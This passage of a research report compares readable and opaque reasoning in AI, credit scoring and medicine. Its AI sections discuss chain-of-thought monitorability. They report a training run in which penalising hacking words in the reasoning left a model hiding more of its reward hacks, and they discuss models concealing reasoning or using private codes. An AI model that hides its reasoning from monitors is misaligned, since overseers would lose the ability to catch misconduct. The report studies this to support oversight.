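|---|---|---|
| Mathematical expressions | About equal | 2.5 times |
| Ordinary sentences | About equal | 6.9 times |

The saving is larger for ordinary sentences, presumably because they use many tokens for each step of the mathematics. Much of the overhead of readable reasoning in this test therefore comes from grammar and connecting words, and terse notation removes part of it while staying readable to anyone who knows the notation. LOTUS still depends on written reasoning, because someone has to supply the solutions it learns from.

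*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a model repeatedly refines a fixed-size latent workspace. This design was consistently better than an earlier method that produces latent thoughts one after another, and it had the lowest total delay of the methods compared, including written reasoning.

Both papers emphasise time, which can fall even when compute rises. Suppose a written solution takes 60 tokens, and so 60 passes through the model in sequence. A latent workspace with 60 positions that the model refines six times takes only six sequential passes. But each pass covers all 60 positions, so the model does the work of 360 token calculations instead of 60. It can still finish sooner, because a chip that produces one token at a time leaves most of its capacity idle. A user who wants a quick answer gains a great deal from this, while a company whose chips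 are already fully occupied may gain nothing.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that experiments often change the form of the reasoning and the amount of computation together, so it's unclear which one improved the score. A fair test would hold compute equal and vary only whether the intermediate steps are in words. The LOTUS results show that a small model can match written reasoning on mathematics in less time. They don't show that it reasons better at equal compute, and the model has only three billion weights, far fewer than leading systems.

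At least one leading system does use loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI built them into part of its Astra model but limited their use to keep the reasoning legible. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI nevertheless acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in some tests. The company called the decline in monitorability serious, but said Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

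The loops may not be the main cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models also get better at reasoning without written steps as initial training makes them better at predicting text. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link. If the link holds, a ban on latent reasoning would not be enough to keep the reasoning in the text, because an ordinary model can do more and more of it without writing it down.

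### The monitorability tax

A developer can also get more of the reasoning into words by choosing a smaller model and letting it write for longer. OpenAI studied this in December 2025. It defined monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task or relied on a hint. OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the model's situation and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output.

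The company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models at equal capability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model run at low effort, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

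The smaller model's extra writing costs compute. Ignoring some smaller terms, the compute for an answer is proportional to the model's weights multiplied by the tokens it writes:

monitorability tax = (small model's weights × its tokens) / (large model's weights × its tokens) − 1

If a model with 100 billion weights needs 1,000 tokens for a task and one with 10 billion needs 20,000, the smaller model uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. The user may also wait longer, because the smaller model has to write 20 times as many tokens in sequence, even though each takes less time. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include waiting time.

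OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer with spare compute could let either the large model or the smaller one reason for longer. Given the same amount of compute, the smaller model would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. The term's two uses parallel the compute-equivalent cost and the accuracy gap, except that the compute here is for running the model, not training it.

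OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably didn't fit the trend, so some of the pattern may be due to chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar problems, and on some it might never catch up, however much reasoning it wrote.

Developers can also question the model after it answers. OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor both the new chain of thought and the reply. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The replies alone helped less because the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did. Developers can limit follow-up questions to answers that look suspicious, so this could take much less compute than making every answer longer.

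### When readable text leaves out the reasoning

All of these tradeoffs yield text that people can read, but they don't guarantee that the text contains the reasoning that produced the answer. Google found by accident how much the text and the reasoning can differ.

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

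If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% describes features of the solutions, not the number of hacks. Still, anyone who tracked hacking by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

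In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the change, though the evidence is only two small runs. A test like DeepSeek's, which checks only which language the words belong to, would probably have missed it.

The text can also be a poor guide when nobody has put pressure on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought mattered to the outcome, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for right ones. A reader may understand every sentence of a correct solution and still not know which ones the answer depended on.

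Correcting a step is also less dependable than correcting a concept score. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of 13 models and had the models finish the problems. A wrong calculation reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, and larger models lost much less. The larger models may have noticed the error and repaired it, or they may have relied less on the written steps in the first place, which would be bad for oversight. We can't tell which from the loss of accuracy alone. Size helped less with errors in converting units, which still reduced the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5%.

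Training may be able to restore some of the connection between a model's chain of thought and its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information. The stage uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model to look good to a particular checker. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one where training to write shorter chains had caused the decline. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the final answer depend more on the chain of thought.

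However, a mutual information reward doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. A private code that determined the answer would earn the full reward, just as a leaky "red wing" score can encode the species. Monitors predicted better in these tests, which suggests that the models kept to ordinary meanings, but a much longer run with the same reward might also need something like DeepSeek's language reward.

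## Does credit scoring show that a demand for explanations can last?

Experiments can measure how much capability an AI system loses when it has to reason through human concepts, but not whether people will keep accepting that loss. Consumer lending offers some evidence. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and that requirement has stayed in force as they moved from simple scorecards to models with hundreds of inputs.

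### What the US rule requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress gave rejected applicants a right to reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, now maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. *Reg B adverse action*, a post on a website for bankers, quotes the rule, under which a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

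The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, though the applicant has to guess whether it was too short. The interpretation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it says more than four are unlikely to help.

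### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several factors, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The points usually come from logistic regression, a method that predicts the odds of default from a weighted sum. Lenders first divide each factor into bands and give each band a number, its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of repayers in the band / share of defaulters in the band)

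If 30% of past repayers and 10% of past defaulters had never missed a payment, the band for no missed payments gets a value of ln(30/10), or about 1.1. The regression then sets each factor's weight. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), this method became the industry standard by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending.

Suppose the pass mark is 180 and an applicant scores 140:

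| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 62 | 70 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 36 | 60 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 39 | 45 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 225 |

The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. In the first, the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, and the largest shortfalls are 22 points for missed payments and 15 for the share of credit in use. In the second, the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the largest shortfalls are 35 points for length of credit history and 30 for missed payments. So even when anyone can read the whole model, the two "principal reasons" a lender gives for the same score depend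 partly on the comparison it chooses.

### Reasons from boosted trees and neural networks

A boosted model may add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, so lenders have no table of points to read. They can instead use a post-hoc method to estimate how much each input contributed to an applicant's predicted risk, then translate the largest contributions into standard phrases called reason codes.

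The most common method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 10%. It predicts 16% given only an applicant's missed payments, 12% given only the share of credit in use, and 24% given both. If missed payments are added first, they raise the prediction by 6 points and credit use raises it by 8. If credit use is added first, it raises the prediction by 2 points and missed payments raise it by 12. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 9 points to missed payments and 5 to credit use, which add up to the whole rise from 10% to 24%. With hundreds of inputs there are too many orders to try, so software approximates the result.

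LIME, another method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum to those predictions. The weights indicate which inputs matter for applicants like this one, but not how the model reached its answer.

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such tools with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. They trained models to predict credit card default from real credit bureau records with 652 inputs. Seven technology companies then applied their own explanation tools, and the research team added open-source ones. To test a tool, the team took the inputs it had identified, changed them in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. With some tools, the risk fell further than when the team changed randomly chosen or closely correlated inputs,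 but other tools did no better than a random choice.

The better tools largely agreed once the team grouped related inputs. A complex model may treat payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, and two tools can pick different ones while both pointing to late payments. But nobody knew the true reasons for any prediction, so the team could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. The study also didn't cover the translation into reason codes, which loses further detail. Blattner and Spiess note that a lender may have to compress what it knows about hundreds or thousands of inputs into four phrases.

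The reasons were also of limited use to applicants who wanted to qualify later. Even when the best tools identified the inputs, improving only those few was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval, though improving wider groups of related inputs could.

### The law in late 2026

In a 2022 circular on credit refusals by complex algorithms, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also reminded lenders that use approximate explanations to check that those explanations are accurate. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from its sample checklist when that phrase didn't match the real reason.

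The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and brought back only if needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agency thought the circulars misstated the law.

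The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the federal code checked in August 2026, still contains the sample refusal forms. The CFPB has loosened other protections, and Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* refers to a recent rollback of its fair lending rules. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the text of the regulation, but lenders no longer have the regulator's published view that an unexplainable model is unlawful.

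Other authorities have meanwhile become more active. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show refused customers all the data the AI system used and let them correct mistakes. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the state's rules would also cover both activities. At the federal level, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

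### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Two Court of Justice rulings have extended how far this right applies to credit. In one, a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that the bank made the final choice.

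In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests.

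A company can find out how different data would change a result by rerunning the model on altered records, even if the model is opaque. So although the ruling requires more than the American letter does, it doesn't require a readable model.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the model itself. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires them to be transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output. People can also ask the lender to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

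### How much accuracy readable models lose

Credit researchers usually report AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks defaulters above repayers. In Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, the comparison covers 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The table sets its averages beside the results from Blattner and Spiess:

| Study | Logistic regression | Opaque model | Difference in AUC |
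|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Spiess | 0.820 | Neural network, 0.860 | 0.040 |
| Blattner and Spiess | 0.820 | XGBoost (boosted trees), 0.871 | 0.051 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 0.715 | CatBoost (boosted trees), 0.750 | 0.035 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 0.715 | TabPFN-3 (foundation model), 0.764 | 0.050 |

A difference of 0.05 in AUC can matter a good deal to a lender. Suppose 15% of applicants would default, about the rate in the FinRegLab data, and the lender refuses the riskiest fifth. If the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, about 8.0% of approved borrowers default when the AUC is 0.820 and about 6.3% when it is 0.871. Out of 10,000 applicants, the better model would avoid about 130 defaults. With that model, the lender could instead accept the 8.0% default rate and approve about 86% of applicants rather than 80%. These figures are only illustrative,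 because real scores don't follow these curves exactly and profit depends on interest rates and the size of each loss.

These comparisons may exaggerate the loss, however, because logistic regression is a demanding standard of readability. In the FinRegLab study, the logistic model used only 44 of the 652 inputs, so some of the gap reflects missing information rather than the model's form. A more flexible model may perform better and still be readable. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites earlier tests in which one such model, the explainable boosting machine, performed about as well as XGBoost on credit data.

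The best-known example comes from FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score. In 2018 it ran a challenge to explain opaque models that predicted whether people would repay a credit line secured on their home. Rudin's team at Duke submitted a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. This fits Rudin's argument that noisy data allow many good models, some of them simple. But the dataset had only about 10,000 records and 23 inputs, so the challenge was a weak test of what an opaque model could learn from a large lender's files.

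Lenders can also constrain a boosted model without making it fully readable. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, required predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain inputs rose, so that more debt could never lower it. This typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2% on large datasets. On smaller ones with many constrained inputs, the loss was around 2 to 3%, or about 0.02 for an AUC of 0.80. The constraint rules out some absurd reasons, such as refusing someone for having too little debt, but the model still has hundreds of trees, too many for a person to read.

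Foundation models increase the pressure to use opaque models, though mostly for small lenders. Baesens and colleagues reduced nine of the larger datasets to various sizes. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 reached an AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost was only 0.009. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 full datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Lenders can correct this bias with a separate calibration step, but an uncorrected model would be a poor basis for estimating how much capital a bank needs.

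### Does the rule constrain the model or only the letter?

Regulation B applies to the reasons a lender gives, and a lender can usually produce those for any model. Blattner and Spiess noted in 2023 that American law had not generally set a minimum level of transparency for models. A lender that switches from a scorecard to XGBoost and uses SHAP to identify the reasons for its letters can keep all the extra accuracy. It then has no capability cost and pays only to produce and check the explanations.

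The rule has probably had some indirect effect on models. Blattner and Spiess report that many lenders avoided machine learning, or adopted it in ways that gave up much of its value, because they weren't sure they could comply with the regulations. Some chose readable models or added constraints to make their models' behaviour easier to describe. But the letter is only one cause of this caution. Bank supervisors also expect a lender to understand and validate its models, and to show that each relationship in a model has a defensible connection with default. Habit may also have helped scorecards last, so their long survival is not clear evidence that the right to reasons preserved them.

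Some designs try to keep the scorecard and recover the accuracy. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* describes one that adds a separate correction to a logistic regression. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the regression is about the applicant, and the lender can calculate an interpretability ratio for each prediction. The correction resembles the side channels in concept models, but has the advantage that the ratio makes it visible. The lender could still send the applicant a letter that mentions only familiar factors.

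Credit scoring is good evidence that a legal demand for explanations can last for half a century. It is much weaker evidence that companies would accept a large loss of performance for that long, because the rule lets them avoid most of that loss.

### What made the requirement enforceable

Each credit refusal is a dated, recorded decision about a known person. An applicant who gets no reasons knows that something is missing and can complain. If the letter does give reasons, one of them may alert the applicant to a mistake in their credit report. Many uses of AI don't involve decisions of this kind. For example, a language model that helps write a large program makes thousands of small choices, and no particular person is waiting for the reasons behind them.

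The CFPB maintains the text of the rule, but several federal agencies enforce it for different kinds of lender. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records that Congress extended the time limit for private lawsuits from two years to five. Dividing enforcement this way may have helped the requirement last, since applicants can still sue when one agency loses interest, as the CFPB appears to have done in 2025.

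Applying the same rule to all lenders also protects those that comply. If only banks had to give reasons, an online lender could save the expense and perhaps use models that banks couldn't explain. Regulation B requires both to give reasons, but supervision of the models themselves is less even. Baesens and colleagues observe that many financial technology companies use their lighter regulation as non-banks to compete by using advanced AI. When a rule constrains models, lenders exempt from it can gain customers. The right to reasons has largely escaped this pressure because it constrains models so little.

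The requirement to explain credit decisions probably survived because lenders could use an opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards, so they didn't have to choose between accuracy and a lawful letter. A small accuracy gap is a less likely reason, because the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost on the FinRegLab data was large enough to affect profits.

That freedom makes it hard to enforce the accuracy of the reasons. An examiner can easily check that a letter went out within 30 days and named specific factors. To check that those factors drove the decision, the examiner would need access to the model and a reliable way to test the explanation. Some of the commercial and open-source tools in the FinRegLab study did no better than chance.

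## Does medicine accept less accuracy for more explanation?

In the 1990s, a group of medical researchers gave up their most accurate models because nobody could interpret them, whereas lenders could keep an accurate model and explain its decisions afterwards.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A third method, which learned if-then rules, was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

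The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a model that used this pattern to decide admissions would send home the people who most needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

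Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible readable model, similar to an EBM, on 14,199 of the patients. It used 46 features and ten pairs of them. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a much larger dataset. The table gives the AUC for each task:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
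| Additive model with pairs (readable) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so the new model roughly matched them. It learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lower the risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had not produced rules about them.

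A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would probably lower the measured AUC slightly, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. The dangerous pattern therefore probably improves accuracy on past records, and some of the accuracy that the 1990s group gave up may have been useless for deciding whom to admit.

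### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts programs that advise health professionals if they meet four conditions. The FDA (2026) explains these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance reissued in January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as patient records and test results. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

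If software fails the last condition, its maker can still seek to market it as a regulated device, even though the condition looks like a demand for explanation.

The 2026 revision also made the condition easier to meet. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the 2022 version called for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, which is hard to give for machine learning. The new version accepts a summary of the general approach, along with a description of the data and the results of validation studies. The FDA adds that it helps doctors understand a recommendation if they can see how the logic applied to the particular patient, but its guidance isn't binding. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the agency initially issued the revision without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner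 presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

Software for urgent decisions still fails the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also warns that people rely too readily on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

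Software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles can't use the exemption, however clear its explanations are. The FDA reviews it as a device, and can authorise an opaque network if the evidence of safety and effectiveness is good enough. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, according to *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026). One of them diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own. Most of the authorised devices are for radiology, and modern image analysis relies heavily on deep networks that no doctor can interpret.

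In the European Union, AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the device needs outside assessment. As with credit scoring, the system's maker must ensure it is transparent enough for users to interpret its output. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* overstates this requirement when it describes the act as requiring every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning. Even if a model is opaque, a doctor may be able to interpret its risk score by knowing what the score measures, how accurate it is and when it fails. The act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also doesn't cover most medical devices.

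These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed postponing them by up to a year. Makers already have to meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance but no particular kind of model.

### Textbook concepts in medical images

On the knee X-rays, a concept model lost no accuracy, but radiologists grade knees using almost the same concepts. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested concept models more widely, on chest X-rays and skin lesions. They used GPT-4 to turn passages from medical literature into 150 yes-or-no questions for each type of image, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity. A second language model answered the questions from the written reports that accompany X-rays, and the team used the answers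 as labels to train a detector for each concept. Skin lesions had no such reports, so the team used captions written by an AI model. The final predictor is a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs, and training encourages each weight to have the sign that medical knowledge suggests.

The team tested this model, KnoBo, on ten ordinary datasets and on ten with a deliberate shortcut. In one of the latter, each diagnosis came from a different hospital during training, and the hospitals swapped at test time. A model that had learned to recognise the hospital would then get most cases wrong. Other datasets used age, sex, race or skin colour in the same way. The table gives average accuracy:

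| Model | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, shortcut reversed | Skin, ordinary | Skin, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer (opaque) | 70.2% | 17.0% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe (opaque) | 73.8% | 30.7% | 82.8% | 52.1% |
| KnoBo | 73.1% | 58.8% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| KnoBo's concepts with an opaque side channel | 74.7% | 30.6% | 81.7% | 52.0% |
| LaBo | 72.1% | 34.8% | 80.0% | 51.4% |

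On ordinary data, KnoBo scored 0.7 points below the best fully opaque model on X-rays and 6.2 points below on skin lesions. When the shortcut reversed, it scored 28.1 and 22.9 points above the same models. These figures suggest that, in a mixture of ordinary and reversed cases, KnoBo would score higher overall if more than about 2% of the X-rays or a fifth of the skin images were reversed. This is only a rough guide, because the ordinary and reversed results come from different datasets.

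A concept layer alone did not provide this protection. LaBo did much worse than KnoBo on the reversed cases. It chooses its concepts using the training images, so the shortcut can influence the choice. Adding an opaque side channel to KnoBo's concepts removed nearly all of the benefit, presumably because the model could then use the shortcut without going through the concepts.

The team also trained an opaque network on the same concept data, without making its answers pass through the concepts. It reached 55.1% on the reversed X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, and 59.1% on the reversed skin images, well below KnoBo's 70.5%. Most of the benefit for X-rays seems to have come from the medical knowledge used in training, while the bottleneck mattered more for skin images.

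KnoBo still relied partly on the shortcuts. Guessing would score 50% on the reversed datasets, but KnoBo scored only 38.8% when the shortcut was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position during the X-ray. Its concept scores probably contained some information about age and position. The reversals are harsher than most real moves to a new hospital, where a shortcut may stop working without pointing to the wrong answer, so KnoBo's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice.

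### What people say they would trade

In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between a system that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained, one that matched experts and was partly explained, and one that beat experts but gave no explanation. The combined votes were:

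| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a correct diagnosis mattered most to a stroke patient, and one noted that such patients don't usually ask how doctors reached it. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time. The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. Those in the medical cases included a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, while the other cases had recruiters and criminal justice experts but no one who had been the subject of a decision.

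In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found a similar preference in seven studies with 2,475 participants. In representative American and British samples, people rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5, and higher when the stakes were high. But when participants had to choose a point on a slider between complete accuracy and complete explainability, they leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and slightly more when the stakes were high.

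A Danish survey seems to show that people value explainability more than performance in medical AI. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly among hypothetical systems that differed in six ways. Explainability accounted for 27.3% of the weight in their choices and performance for 6.6%. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision counted most, at 46.8%. However, every system was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse care than a doctor's to get an explanation.

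The results of such surveys depend heavily on the range of options offered. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. Some of the AI systems were worse than a general practitioner. Replacing one of these with a system better than a specialist raised the chance that people chose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, and well over half of that increase came from matching the general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points. The survey didn't test explanations, but it supports the idea that people first want competent care and someone to oversee it.

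That can't fully explain the jury votes, since jurors preferred the most accurate system even over one that matched human experts. The jurors had five days to consider what errors would mean for patients, while the Danish respondents chose between brief descriptions such as "somewhat better". The jurors' views are probably better evidence of what people would accept after careful thought, but there were only 36 jurors.

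Clinicians' views also depend on how the question is put. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the choice didn't involve giving up accuracy. In interviews about software that reads heart traces, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* found that most clinicians had no particular need to understand the algorithm if high accuracy was guaranteed.

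### Validation or readability?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for putting accuracy before explanation. He points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than careful measurement of results. On this view, regulators should ask for proof that a system works for a defined purpose and group of patients.

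Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They criticise post-hoc explanations in particular. A heat map, for example, may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals.

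Rudin shares their distrust of post-hoc explanations but concludes instead that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. The asthma rule is a strong argument for this position, because someone found the error by reading the model before anyone used it to decide on admissions. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, because those patients had received the same intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide on admissions could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients had come to harm.

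Validation can in turn catch problems that readers miss. KnoBo's concepts all sound medically relevant, and only tests on the reversed datasets showed that it still relied partly on age and position. The two approaches therefore work better together. The disagreement is over what to do when the most accurate model is opaque. If a readable model is nearly as accurate, as in the pneumonia study, the chance to find hidden errors seems worth the small loss in accuracy. For a skin classifier that is 6 points less accurate, the choice depends on how likely the patients are to differ from those in the training data.

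Higher accuracy in tests also doesn't guarantee more benefit to patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one, and patients don't benefit from a system their doctors ignore. Explanations might also help doctors make better use of the advice. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found this in melanoma diagnosis. But a persuasive explanation can lead a doctor to trust wrong advice, so researchers also have to measure the accuracy of doctor and system together.

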